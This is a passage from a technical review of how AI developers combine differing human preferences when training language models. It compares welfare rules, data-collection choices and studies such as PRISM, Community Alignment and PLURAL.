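Other checks suggest that the average results are more dependable than the individual ones. The researchers refitted everyone's preferences with squared terms, so that a feature could matter more or less as it increased. On Community Alignment, the policy chosen with the simpler preferences lost only 4.0 percent of average welfare when measured with the more complex ones. Individual welfare changed more, with a correlation of 0.79 between the two versions.

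The 74.5 percent accuracy doesn't show how much people differ, because the study doesn't report how well a single shared preference would predict the same choices. Eldagla and colleagues made that comparison on Community Alignment and found almost no benefit from personal weights. They used different features and selected comparisons differently, so the two accuracy figures aren't directly comparable. If their result also holds for the 15 features, the true number of people who do worse than chance could be much smaller than the fitted preferences suggest.

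Wojtowicz and colleagues also chart how one demographic group's participation changes another group's welfare, under the average-welfare optimum and under pooled training. Averaging over many people makes these estimates less noisy than the individual ones. The chart does not show how well off each group is under each rule, and the researchers give no numbers for the effects it does show. They leave open whether their method could limit the harm that one group's preferences do to another.

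### How the choice of participants changes the result

If pooled training acts like a randomly chosen annotator, only the people who provide labels can have their preferences chosen. Kirk and colleagues tested how much the choice of participants matters in their PRISM simulation. In it, a sample of participants picks one existing model for everyone, based on average ratings.

For the main test, they drew samples of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from the balanced American data. They also drew samples of 100 that included only men, only White participants, or only people aged 45 and over. After each draw, they measured how the whole American sample rated the chosen model, and how it fared among people who weren't men, people who weren't White, and people under 45. They repeated the draws many times to get a range of outcomes for each kind of sample.

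Smaller samples were more likely to choose a model that people in general rated lower. Samples of men chose models that were worse for participants who weren't men and for the American sample as a whole. All-White samples chose models that raised the average but left non-White participants worse off.

The average can rise even though some people lose, because the group that gains is larger. If three-quarters of people gain 2 points each and the other quarter lose 4 each, the average rises by half a point. A developer who checked only the average rating would conclude that the unrepresentative sample worked better.

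The results were similar in the British sample. They were also similar when Kirk and colleagues measured how often people chose a model instead of how highly they rated it, so differences in how people use the rating scale can't fully explain them. But the samples were small, and a typical participant had rated only 14 of the 21 models.

The experiment also only let people choose from the same set of finished models. A sample of White Americans could choose a model that suited it but couldn't change how that model behaved. Kirk and colleagues did not train models on the same people's ratings, which might produce larger differences between groups, or smaller ones if the groups' preferences are mostly the same.

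### What it costs to give everyone the same policy

Some of the losses under every rule come from serving everyone with one policy. The coffee test by Brodkey and colleagues, which used real ratings and simulated comparisons, gives an idea of these losses because it included the team's group-based method, GLHF.

None of the policies could move too far from serving all four coffees equally, so no coffee could make up more than about 73 percent of servings.

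| Policy | Average distortion of the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| GLHF, with different mixes for different groups | 1.08 |
| All four coffees equally often, no training | 1.12 |
| GLHF's algorithm, with one mix for everyone | 1.25 |
| NLHF, with one mix for everyone | 1.28 |

A distortion of 1.28 means that the worst-served group gets about 78 percent of the welfare its own best mix would bring. At 1.08, it gets about 93 percent. The row for GLHF's algorithm with a single mix shows that most of the improvement over NLHF came from serving groups differently rather than from the algorithm itself.

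The difference between NLHF's 1.28 and GLHF's 1.08 overstates how much worse a shared policy has to be. Serving the four coffees equally often is also a shared policy, and its figure is 1.12. A shared policy designed to protect the worst-served group should be able to do at least that well if it has accurate ratings, so the gap between GLHF and the best shared policy is at most about 0.04 in this test. The rest of NLHF's shortfall comes from using the population's comparisons to choose a mix that suits some groups badly.

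GLHF kept its advantage over the two trained shared policies when Brodkey and colleagues made the simulated choices less reliable. At a precision of 4, the worst group's distortion was 1.09 with GLHF, 1.23 with its single-mix version and 1.27 with NLHF. At precisions of 1 and below, a version of GLHF that compared randomly chosen pairs did slightly worse than serving the coffees equally, so very noisy data can make group-based training less useful than no training.

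The researchers chose the groups by judgement after looking at a tenth of the data, and included some whose tastes differed from the average. The benefit could be smaller for groups chosen without that information, because it depends on whether membership helps predict what someone wants. Brodkey and colleagues prove that GLHF can come close to a distortion of 1 for a group whose members share a favourite response, as long as the policy is allowed to give that response often enough. If membership doesn't help predict preferences, the worst-case guarantee is no better than for a shared policy.

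In a separate test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas with different ages, education, technical backgrounds and preferred writing styles, and rated six chatbot answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The worst group's distortion was 1.07 with GLHF, 1.35 with its single-mix version and 1.36 with NLHF. Giving the six answers equally often did much worse here, at 1.74, partly because two of them were factually wrong. The personas were written to differ from one another, so the result is weak evidence of how much real users would gain from separate answers.

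## Do comparisons contain the information the rules need?

A person's choice between two responses shows which one they value more, and many noisy choices can show roughly how much more. Choices don't show how well off either response leaves that person, or how this compares with anyone else's position, and max-min and Nash welfare both depend on such facts. Because choices don't supply a zero point for welfare, Wojtowicz and colleagues had to choose one, and they set everyone's zero at a coin flip between two responses.

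### Zero points and scales

In the worked example, responses A, B and C are worth 0.05, 0.30 and 0.40 to the smallest group. If the true values were each 0.5 higher, at 0.55, 0.80 and 0.90, the group's members would make the same choices, because the gaps between responses would be the same. But theirs would no longer be the worst-off group, and max-min would pick B instead of C.

Adding the same constant to every group's rewards can change what Nash welfare picks. With population weights, it picks B. If we add 0.5 to every group's rewards, it picks A, by 1.117 to 1.066, and adding 0.07 is enough to switch the choice. The addition raises low rewards by a larger proportion than high ones, so the rule favors the badly served group less and behaves more like the average.

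Choices also don't determine the scale of the rewards, because they don't separate how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose what they prefer. Doubling the smallest group's rewards also changes the max-min winner from C to B. Multiplying them by five changes the winner under the population-weighted average from A to B, with B scoring 0.690 and A 0.685.

| Change to the rewards | Average | Nash welfare | Max-min |
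|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same amount for every group | Same choice | Can change | Same choice |
| Add different amounts for different groups | Same choice | Can change | Can change |
| Multiply every group's rewards by the same positive number | Same choice | Same choice | Same choice |
| Multiply different groups' rewards by different positive numbers | Can change | Same choice | Can change |

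The table leaves out the KL penalty. With the penalty, doubling everyone's rewards has the same effect as halving the penalty's strength.

The average is the only rule of the three that doesn't need a zero point. Shirali and colleagues defend it on this ground, but their proof treats the scale as known. If precision can differ between groups, choices don't determine the average either, because rescaling a group's rewards has the same effect as changing its weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues also cite John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which derives weighted sums from axioms about rational social preferences but doesn't determine the weights. So all three rules need information that comparisons lack. The average needs a common scale, Nash welfare needs a zero point for each group, and max-min needs both.

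### One comparison per person

A known zero and scale still wouldn't be enough if each person supplied only one comparison. Halpern and colleagues describe one response worth 2 to everybody and another worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare and max-min both rank the first response higher. The comparisons split evenly, as they would if the two responses' values were swapped or if everyone were indifferent. They therefore can't determine which response the egalitarian rules should pick.

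This limit remains even where developers can learn the average. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, that everyone's vector of weights has the same geometric length, and that a developer can find two responses that differ in any chosen combination of features. One comparison per person then reveals the average, despite the general impossibility result, because the developer can vary the pairs. The stronger a preference is, the larger the change to the pair needed to reverse it.

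One comparison per person doesn't reveal how much people's rewards vary around the average. Suppose half a population wants religious language in responses, the other half objects to it equally strongly, and nobody cares about anything else. A second population divides in the same way over response length. In both populations, every comparison splits evenly. A developer who wants to avoid large losses for anyone should stay neutral on religion in the first population and on length in the second, but the two datasets look the same.

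Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out how much a split can hide. They describe each pair of responses with three numbers:

- $\mu$ is the average direction of preference, from −1 to 1.
- $\tau$ is persistent disagreement, the variance between people in how they tend to choose.
- $\alpha$ is the share of answers that would have been a tie or an abstention if the form had allowed it.

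Anonymous forced choices determine only $\mu$. The other two can take any non-negative values for which

$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu| \quad\text{and}\quad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2.$$

If 70 percent of people pick the first response, $\mu$ is 0.4. Up to 60 percent of the answers could then come from people with no preference, and $\tau$ could be anything from 0 to 0.84.

Researchers can estimate $\tau$ by asking some people the same question twice. Two people disagree with each other more often than one person changes their answer, and the difference between the two rates is exactly $\tau/2$. If the rates are 50 percent and 20 percent, $\tau$ is 0.6. The method assumes that the second answer doesn't depend on the first, but people who remember their first answer may simply repeat it, which would make passing whims look like stable preferences. Researchers can estimate $\alpha$ by including a "no preference"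 button. Saravanan and colleagues tested these estimates only on data generated from their own model.

A developer can learn from repeated questions whether opposed camps exist, but not how much either camp stands to lose. Someone who always picks a response worth 0.05 more adds as much to $\tau$ as someone who always picks one worth 0.80 more.

### What a few comparisons per person recover

Ge and colleagues show that two comparisons per person are enough to learn the spread under their assumptions. Let $\theta$ be a person's list of feature weights. The developer draws a random direction $q$ in the space of features, shows the person two responses that differ in that direction, and records whether he or she prefers the one further along it. If the developer averages the directions a person says yes to, counting a no as zero, the result points the same way as $\theta$. Averaging over people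 as well gives the population's mean weights. With two random directions per person, the same idea gives the average products of the weights:

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta\theta^\top] = \frac{1}{c^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{yes to } q_1 \text{ and } q_2\}\; q_1 q_2^\top\big],$$

where $c$ is a known constant that depends on the number of features. From these two sets of numbers, called the first and second moments, a developer can calculate the mean and standard deviation of people's rewards for any response.

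This makes it possible to maximise risk-adjusted welfare, Ge and colleagues' term for the mean reward minus $\kappa$ times the standard deviation. In the worked example with population weights, this rule picks A when $\kappa$ is below about 0.45, B when it is between about 0.45 and 1.68, and C when it is higher. However, halving the guaranteed error requires sixteen times as many people for risk-adjusted welfare, compared with four times as many for the average.

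Nash welfare depends on the average logarithm of people's rewards, which the first two moments don't determine. Ge and colleagues approximate the logarithm with a polynomial, whose average they can calculate from higher moments. Their method requires every reward to be positive and lie in a known range. If the range is 0.05 to 0.90, their error bound guarantees that six moments are enough to tell A from B in the worked example.

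In principle, two comparisons per person determine all the moments, but the number of people the guarantee requires for the sixth moment then grows with roughly the 20th power of the number of features. If each person answers six comparisons, it grows with only the third power. Community Alignment's median of 67 choices per person is therefore an advantage, although the method assumes that prompts and responses cover all directions evenly, and Community Alignment's don't.

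Even if we knew everyone's weights exactly, comparisons would not determine the zero point of their rewards. Shifting every response's features by the same amount changes no comparison, but it moves each person's rewards by an amount that depends on their weights, which can change the response that Nash welfare picks. This method sets zero reward wherever the feature scores happen to be zero. It also sets the scale by assuming that everyone's weight vectors have equal length, so someone who hardly minds what a chatbot writes counts as much as someone who minds a great deal.

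Other kinds of question can be more informative. Ge and colleagues prove that asking each person one graded question, whether they *strongly* prefer a response, can identify the whole distribution of weights, but only if "strongly" means the same gap in reward for everyone. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that choices between two responses can't reveal how people's rewards for different responses are correlated, while choices of the best of three can. Community Alignment's annotators chose the best of four, so splitting their choices into pairs may discard useful information.

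### What response times add

People tend to decide faster when they feel strongly. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard model from psychology in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold $b$ in favour of one option. The evidence drifts towards the preferred option at a rate $v$ equal to the difference in reward. The person picks the first option with probability $\sigma(2bv)$, so choices alone reveal only the product $bv$.

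Response times separate caution ($b$) from strength of preference ($v$). Suppose one person has $b=1$ and $v=1$, and another is twice as cautious but has half as strong a preference. Both pick the first option 88 percent of the time, but the second person takes four times as long on average.

Echenique and colleagues prove that with response times, one anonymous choice per person is enough to recover the average preference. They tested the method on 13,793 decisions by 98 people between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. They measured similarity to the average of the participants' own fitted preferences, where 1 is perfect. Their method reached about 0.998, while pooling the choices levelled off at about 0.993 to 0.994. Both are close to perfect, so the test gives little idea of how much response times would help on questions that divide people more.

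The proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold, which amounts to assuming equal choice precision. Annotators who are more careful or are reading in a second language would seem to have weaker preferences than they do. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for different thresholds and for the time people spend taking in the options. The standard preference datasets for language models don't yet record response times. Response times also measure the gap between two options, so they don't supply the zero point that Nash welfare and max-min need.

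### Rescaling each group's rewards

A common fix is to rescale rewards so that each group's worst response scores 0 and its best scores 1. This involves a value judgement that every group has the same amount at stake. Rescaling is attractive if groups should have an equal say, but it gives a nearly indifferent group as much influence as one that cares intensely.

The result also depends on which responses the developer includes. If we rescale the rewards for A, B and C, the population-weighted average still picks A over B, by 0.60 to 0.52, while max-min switches from C to B. If we then add a response D, worth 0 to the largest group, 0.45 to the middle group and 0.20 to the smallest, the average picks B over A, by 0.77 to 0.60, even though neither rule would choose D. This happens because D widens the largest group's range, which shrinks that group's rescaled gap between A and B from 0.75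 to 0.33. A language model can write endless bad responses, so the developer has no natural place to set the bottom of the scale.

Research on distortion uses a looser convention. As Halpern and colleagues describe it, everyone's rewards need only lie between 0 and 1, so some people can have more at stake than others. But distortion is a ratio, so it depends on where zero is set. In the worked example, adding 0.5 to all the rewards lowers B's distortion from 1.17 to 1.09, although B is still just as far behind A.

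### Taking ratings at face value

PRISM's 1 to 100 ratings provide both a zero point and a scale, but using them unadjusted assumes that "Terrible" and "Perfect" mean the same to everybody. A constant difference in harshness doesn't matter for the average, because it lowers a person's scores for every response equally, but it can decide the outcome under max-min. If people in one country give everything 10 points less than others would, max-min may treat them as the worst-off group and train the model for them.

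Subtracting each person's average rating removes this effect, but it also removes any evidence that the models serve some people badly. Someone who rated every response 20 because they were all useless to them would look the same as someone who rated every response 80.

In their follow-up study, Kirk and colleagues avoided the problem by turning the PRISM ratings into pairs of preferred and rejected responses for fine-tuning. The pairs don't record how high the ratings were or how far apart. The follow-up also asked participants how much they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription. Money has a natural zero and a common unit, but richer people can offer more of it, so a developer who maximised willingness to pay would favour them.

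### Measuring gains over a reference model

The remaining repair is to measure each group's gain over a reference, such as the model before training. A constant added to all of a group's rewards then cancels out. This solves the zero-point problem for Nash welfare, which also doesn't need a common scale between groups, so it is the only one of the three rules whose choice then depends only on differences within each group. Scale still matters within a group, because the group's reward is an average over its members.

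Max-min still requires comparing the sizes of different groups' gains. A welfare floor at zero only requires knowing whether someone gains or loses, and rescaling their rewards doesn't change that. But the developer still needs a common scale to maximise the average above the floor.

The choice of reference is a value judgement, because it treats what people already have as something they are entitled to keep. In the worked example, A is the largest group's favourite, B is the middle group's and C is the smallest group's. Whichever is the reference, switching to another makes some group worse off, so max-min keeps the reference and Nash welfare can't justify leaving it. Having many prompts allows more trades that benefit everyone, but a group that the starting model already favours still bargains from a stronger position. Using a coin flip between two responses as the reference avoids favouring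 the existing model, but the value of the coin flip depends on which responses are in the pair.

### What the published comparisons used

Experiments on these rules have used several different conventions.

| Comparison | Zero point | What puts people or groups on one scale |
|---|---|---|
| Wojtowicz and colleagues, individual annotators | A coin flip between two responses | The size of each person's fitted preferences |
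| Srewa and colleagues, opinion polls | The worst possible match with a group's answers | The formula for closeness |
| Alamdari and colleagues, simulated agents (evaluation only) | The bottom of each agent's own range | Each agent's own range |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, simulated groups (evaluation only) | The original model | Win rates, which count each comparison once |
| Ramesh and colleagues, five countries | Not needed | Each group's training loss |

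Ramesh and colleagues' loss depends only on differences between responses, so it doesn't need a zero point. Chakraborty and colleagues' win rates ignore strength of preference, so a tiny improvement for 60 percent of a group counts for more than a large improvement for 55 percent.

Wojtowicz and colleagues' choice of zero is clear and easy to defend, but their scale is more doubtful. In the kidney and food donation data, people differed mostly in the size of their fitted preferences rather than in what they wanted, and differences in how consistently they chose could produce the same pattern. On Community Alignment, people differed more in what they wanted. The finding there that some annotators do worse than a coin flip doesn't depend on the scale, but the share of average welfare lost under random dictatorship does.

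## How much does the result depend on how the data were collected?

A comparison can reveal a preference only about something the candidate responses differ on. If someone asks for help with grief and all four candidates are secular, an annotator who wanted a religious answer has to choose on other grounds, such as length or tone. No rule the developer later applies can recover the religious preference from that choice. If such gaps are common, how developers collect data could matter more than the rule they use to combine it.

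### How similar models' responses are

Zhang and colleagues gave 21 models the everyday prompts from their survey of 15,000 people. They used GPT-4o to compare each response with the balanced one that participants had seen, and to place each model on the survey's two dimensions: traditional or secular values, and "survival" (security) or "self-expression" (autonomy) values. In English, nearly every model leaned secular and towards self-expression. Only 41 percent of participants scored within the range the models covered. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

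The 41 percent figure is the share of participants who counted as matched, meaning that both their scores were at least as high as the lowest model's. It doesn't measure how many people the models' responses suit. If those minimum scores were at the balanced point and each participant saw seven prompts per dimension, about 35 percent of people choosing at random among the three prepared responses would also count as matched.

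The figure also excludes every case in which a participant chose the fourth option, Llama's default response. Participants chose it 61 percent of the time in the United States, 53 percent in Italy, 51 percent in France, 45 percent in Brazil and 35 percent in India, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. The default may have been better written than the prepared responses, but many people evidently like what models usually write.

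For training, it matters more whether a set of candidates includes an alternative at all. When a model wrote four responses independently, at least one expressed traditional values in 15 percent of sets and survival values in 30 percent, averaged across the models. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of each next word more random, varied the wording but did not reliably increase the variety of values.

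Negatively correlated sampling raised these figures to 60 and 53 percent, even though the instructions did not mention any particular values. An annotator who judges 20 sets would then see a traditional option in about 12 of them instead of 3.

### Why no rule can repair a missing option

Suppose group $g$'s reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, with $\phi_k(y)$ measuring feature $k$ and $\theta_{g,k}$ the group's weight for it. The group's choice between $y$ and $y'$ depends on

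$$\sum_k \theta_{g,k}\,\big[\phi_k(y)-\phi_k(y')\big].$$

If feature $k$ is religious language and the candidates never differ in it, the bracket for that feature is always zero and $\theta_{g,k}$ drops out. A group that wants religious language and a group that dislikes it then make the same choices, if their other preferences match. The average-reward, max-min and Nash objectives all start from the fitted rewards, so none of them can reflect this disagreement.

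Ratings help only a little. An annotator who rates all four candidates "Terrible" shows that something is missing, but not what.

A preference for an option that appears only occasionally can still be learned, but it takes more data. At 15 percent coverage, a developer needs four times as many sets as at 60 percent to collect the same number of informative choices. If the group that wants the rare option is small, this worsens the estimation problem that max-min training already has.

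### Training on different candidates

To test how much the candidate responses matter, Zhang and colleagues trained models on 5,463 of PRISM's opening prompts and held out 608 for testing. They prepared three sets of candidates: PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models; responses sampled independently from Llama-3.3-70B; and responses from the same model with negatively correlated sampling. GPT-4o chose the response in each set that best expressed a target value, such as traditional values.

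They used four training methods:

- **Prompting** shows the model ten examples of preferred responses without changing the model itself.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to imitate the preferred responses.
- **DPO** follows the fine-tuning and uses both preferred and rejected responses.
- **Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)** also follows the fine-tuning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and training favours those that score above their average. Here, the score came from GPT-4o's comparison of each response with a stored candidate.

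The table shows how often GPT-4o judged that the adapted model expressed the target value better than the original model, so 50 percent means no change. Each cell gives the percentage for Llama-3.1-8B, then for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Target value and method | Independent responses, one model | PRISM's original responses | Negatively correlated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular, prompting | 50.3 / 50.2 | 50.2 / 50.4 | 53.8 / 56.2 |
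| Secular, fine-tuning | 51.3 / 49.7 | 49.9 / 50.6 | 57.0 / 55.3 |
| Secular, DPO | 52.8 / 51.0 | 52.7 / 51.9 | 70.1 / 64.0 |
| Secular, GRPO | 51.9 / 48.6 | 49.9 / 50.0 | 64.4 / 54.6 |
| Traditional, prompting | 49.0 / 50.5 | 51.1 / 51.6 | 52.5 / 58.5 |
| Traditional, fine-tuning | 49.5 / 50.2 | 56.3 / 54.1 | 69.6 / 70.8 |
| Traditional, DPO | 48.9 / 49.8 | 56.3 / 52.9 | 81.2 / 81.6 |
| Traditional, GRPO | 51.2 / 61.6 | 58.3 / 58.9 | 82.7 / 79.4 |
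| Self-expression, prompting | 60.9 / 57.7 | 54.5 / 56.2 | 77.0 / 86.2 |
| Self-expression, fine-tuning | 56.8 / 51.2 | 52.3 / 53.6 | 77.1 / 70.3 |
| Self-expression, DPO | 67.6 / 59.0 | 63.2 / 61.5 | 95.8 / 87.1 |
| Self-expression, GRPO | 57.0 / 43.3 | 53.8 / 50.1 | 87.7 / 63.7 |
| Survival, prompting | 40.1 / 43.3 | 49.4 / 52.3 | 42.8 / 53.0 |
| Survival, fine-tuning | 46.9 / 52.2 | 61.4 / 60.0 | 73.9 / 78.4 |
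| Survival, DPO | 50.9 / 58.1 | 61.6 / 60.0 | 80.8 / 85.2 |
| Survival, GRPO | 49.2 / 57.3 | 65.0 / 62.2 | 79.6 / 88.4 |

Negatively correlated responses gave better results than PRISM's original responses in 31 of the 32 comparisons. Averaged over the four values and two models, DPO's win rate rose from 57.5 to 80.7 percent. The choice of method also mattered much more with the negatively correlated responses, which contained a clear contrast. Average win rates ranged from 60.0 to 80.7 percent on those responses, compared with 52.0 percent for prompting to 57.5 percent for DPO on the originals.

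The GRPO results probably exaggerate the effect of the candidate responses. With weak KL penalties, models trained on PRISM's original responses collapsed into answering "no" to almost everything, so Zhang and colleagues usually gave those runs a stronger penalty. Negatively correlated sampling added 13.6 and 4.6 points in the two comparisons with equal penalties, and 14.5 to 33.9 points in the other six.

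GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses and scored the trained models, so no human preferences entered this experiment. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, it was 86 percent accurate for traditional versus secular values and 78 percent accurate for survival versus self-expression. Zhang and colleagues argue that using the same judge throughout still gives a fair test of whether the candidates make a preference learnable. But GPT-4o judged responses on only one value, whereas real annotators also care about accuracy and tone.

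Community Alignment used negatively correlated sampling to generate its candidate responses, yet Eldagla and colleagues found almost no benefit from fitting personal preferences to its English comparisons. More varied responses can reveal stable differences between people only if those differences exist.

The experiment also didn't compare rules for combining preferences, and the choice of candidate responses can favour some rules over others. Pooling is the most vulnerable to this because its rankings depend on which other responses are included. Its stronger guarantees also assume that candidates are sampled from the starting model in the usual way, which negatively correlated sampling deliberately changes.

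### Building preferences from a values survey

Varied candidate responses don't help capture a country's preferences if nobody from that country judges them. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) criticise PRISM for its small samples outside the West. By their count, it has nine participants from India, nine from Japan, and one each from Brazil and Malaysia. Community Alignment has many more annotators in India and Brazil but covers only five countries. *PLURAL* also argues that both datasets mostly record reactions to generic chatbot responses, which makes it hard to isolate cultural values.

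PLURAL starts with the Integrated Values Survey, a set of interviews with 156,658 people in 92 countries. Its first release uses 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, chosen to match the national population on sex, age and education. A language model uses one person's background and answers to related survey questions to generate a situation in which that person might ask for advice. It also generates one response that fits the person's answers and one that conflicts with them. A further step lengthens both responses.

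This produced about 500,000 examples. The preferences between responses are synthetic, because the real survey respondents never saw the responses. Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 examples by hand and found that 98 percent were faithful to the survey answers.

Countries look much more distinct in these data than in Zhang and colleagues' survey, where people in different countries chose similar responses to everyday prompts. A simple classifier identified which of five countries a person came from 89 percent of the time using the original survey answers and 78 percent of the time using the generated preferences, compared with 20 percent by chance. A classifier can combine many small differences, so two countries may not disagree sharply on any one question. Still, the comparison suggests that a developer's choice between values questions and everyday prompts can determine whether countries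 seem to need separate treatment.

Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to train a separate version of Llama-3.1-8B for each country. For India and Brazil, they also trained versions on Community Alignment, using only the prompts that annotators had written themselves. Each model answered 900 dilemmas, and an AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 7 on nine cultural dimensions. The researchers then compared the average scores with national scores from a survey of middle managers.

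PLURAL reduced the average error for India by 28 percent, from 1.30 to 0.94. Community Alignment gave a moderate improvement for India and none for Brazil, although it supplied more training examples than PLURAL for both India (53,988 against 18,096) and Brazil (32,648 against 18,157).

The two models were closer when people compared them. Thirty-seven raters in India and 35 in Brazil saw pairs of responses and chose the one more typical of their country's values. They picked the PLURAL model's response 62 percent of the time in India and 52 percent in Brazil, and only the Indian result was statistically significant. The prompts came from the 36 on which the two models' automated scores differed most, so the test probably overstates how different the models would seem in ordinary use.

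The type of test also favored PLURAL, because it asked for decisions on dilemmas and the models that wrote PLURAL's examples had instructions to take sides. A model can get better at expressing a country's typical values without becoming the chatbot people there prefer to use.

Another test used the same generation method and changed only the source of the preferences. With about 5,000 examples for India, preferences based on invented personas reduced the error by 7 percent, while preferences based on real survey answers reduced it by 18 percent. So the survey answers supplied information that the language models did not produce from the personas alone.

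Much of that information was lost in training. The five country models kept only 18 percent of the variation between the countries' cultural scores. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses kept 23 percent after one pass through the data and 30 percent after two. The choice of training method therefore still mattered, even with better data.

### Design choices compared with group differences

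In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of effect using real people's ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five responses on five qualities, giving 27,375 ratings in all. All the prompts were about gender. They generated the responses with a model that had no safety training and sometimes instructed it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, so these responses also varied in values by design.

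Ali and colleagues trained seven models on different versions of the data. They focused on toxicity and emotional awareness, meaning how well a response recognises the user's feelings. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' responses. The figures below are averages across the seven models, and a difference of 0.05 is about 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Quality measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|
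| Women's ratings or men's | Toxicity | 0.035 |
| Liberals' ratings or conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| White participants' ratings or Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Five-point scale or two-point scale | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| All ratings kept or ratings averaged | Toxicity | 0.013 |
| All ratings kept or majority vote | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| All ratings kept or unanimous ratings only | Toxicity | 0.203 |
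| DPO or GRPO | Toxicity | 0.139 |
| DPO or GRPO | Emotional awareness | 0.055 |

The first option in each row gave lower toxicity or higher emotional awareness. For toxicity, switching from DPO to GRPO made four times as much difference as switching from women's ratings to men's, and using a majority vote made more than twice as much. The choice of rating scale had about the same effect as the choice of group. For emotional awareness, the training method had only a slightly larger effect than the group differences. The results therefore support the claim that some design choices, but not all, matter more than the choice of group.

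Requiring unanimity may affect the result mostly by shrinking the dataset. People disagreed about roughly 85 percent of the 1,761 prompt-response pairs, even though each pair had only about three raters, so a unanimous dataset would contain around 260 pairs. Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, because both leave at most one label per pair. Averaging reduced toxicity by 0.229 relative to the untrained models, and majority voting reduced it by 0.158.

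That comparison is effectively between two rules for combining preferences. If three people rate a response's toxicity at 2, 2 and 5, the majority label is 2 and the average is 3, so only the average reflects the third person's strong objection. A developer who calls this step data cleaning is still choosing whose judgement counts, so one of the study's largest "design" effects is also evidence that the rule matters.

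The scores don't show which groups the trained models served best. In the original ratings, Black participants tended to find the responses more emotionally aware than White participants did. GPT-4o-mini then gave lower scores for emotional awareness to the models trained on Black participants' ratings. This could mean that GPT-4o-mini's standard is closer to the White participants' standard, not that Black users would find those models less aware. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time, but the experts' standard may differ from the groups' standards.

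People within each group also disagreed a good deal. Their agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training on one group's ratings therefore still meant combining conflicting judgements.

### Whose preferences to ask about next

Developers increasingly use language models to predict people's preferences and ask people directly only some of the time. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, apply welfare rules to the choice of whom to ask. They measure how well the training data represent person $i$ by $U_i(S)$, which is 1 minus the average squared error of that person's labels after the developer has asked the set of questions $S$. The developer chooses $S$, within a fixed budget, to maximise

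$$J(S)=\sum_i w_i\,h_\rho\big(U_i(S)+\varepsilon\big), \qquad h_\rho(u)=\begin{cases}u^\rho/\rho & \rho\ne 0\\ \log u & \rho=0.\end{cases}$$

Here $w_i$ is the person's weight and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, set to 0.5 in the experiments. This is the power-mean family again, with $\rho$ in place of $p$. Setting $\rho = 1$ gives the average, and lower values favour the people whose preferences the data represent worst.

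The value of asking person $i$ about comparison $j$ is roughly proportional to

$$s_{ij}\,w_i\,(U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the estimated error that the answer would remove. Suppose two people have equal weights and one is at 0.75 while the other is at 0.85. With $\rho$ at −5, removing the same error counts 1.59 times as much for the first person. After each choice of question, the algorithm updates that person's $U_i$ and picks the question with the highest value. Ding and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the best set of questions for the estimated errors.

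The developer can't know the true error before asking the person, so the method estimates it from other models' predictions. If the main model predicts a 90 percent chance that a person prefers a response and the other models average 30 percent, the estimated error is 0.57. If the other models also average 90 percent, it is 0.09. But if all the models mispredict someone's preferences in the same way, that person will wrongly appear well represented. This is a realistic concern, given the similarity Zhang and colleagues found among 21 models.

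Ding and colleagues tested the method mainly on simulated personas with synthetic preferences. The table shows the quality of the training labels after the developer had asked about 20 percent of the comparisons. Each cell gives the average across personas, then the average for the worst-represented tenth, with 100 as a perfect score. In the last column, $\rho$ is −5 and a randomly chosen tenth of the personas has double weight.

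| Simulated personas | No questions | Random questions | Welfare-aware, plain average | Welfare-aware, with priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 81.9 / 77.1 | 85.5 / 81.8 | 90.4 / 87.5 | 90.2 / 87.1 |
| Asia | 81.3 / 77.4 | 85.0 / 81.7 | 89.8 / 87.1 | 89.7 / 86.8 |
| North America | 81.8 / 77.6 | 85.5 / 82.3 | 90.2 / 87.8 | 90.0 / 87.2 |
| Europe | 81.5 / 77.9 | 85.2 / 82.3 | 90.1 / 87.1 | 90.0 / 87.1 |

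Choosing the questions well raised the worst tenth by about 5 to 6 points compared with choosing them at random, even when the aim was only to maximise the average. Changing the welfare rule by moving $\rho$ from 1 to −5, with equal weights, raised the worst tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 points. Doubling the weight on some personas helped them by about 4 points but slightly lowered the average.

Ding and colleagues then trained models on the resulting labels with DPO and tested how well they predicted preferences on new comparisons. With 20 percent of the synthetic "human" labels and the priorities switched on, the method achieved 75 to 86 percent of the average improvement from a full set of those labels. For the worst tenth, it achieved 72 to 105 percent. This figure can exceed 100 percent because training on every label doesn't guarantee the best model.

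In the two regions where the welfare settings were varied, each measure for the personas used in training changed by at most 0.13 points, while the advantage over random questions was at least 0.37 points. This is close to a direct test of whether data collection matters more than the welfare rule, and here it did. But the rule only decided whom to ask. The trained model received a description of each persona and could respond to each one differently, so it never had to choose a single response for personas who disagreed.

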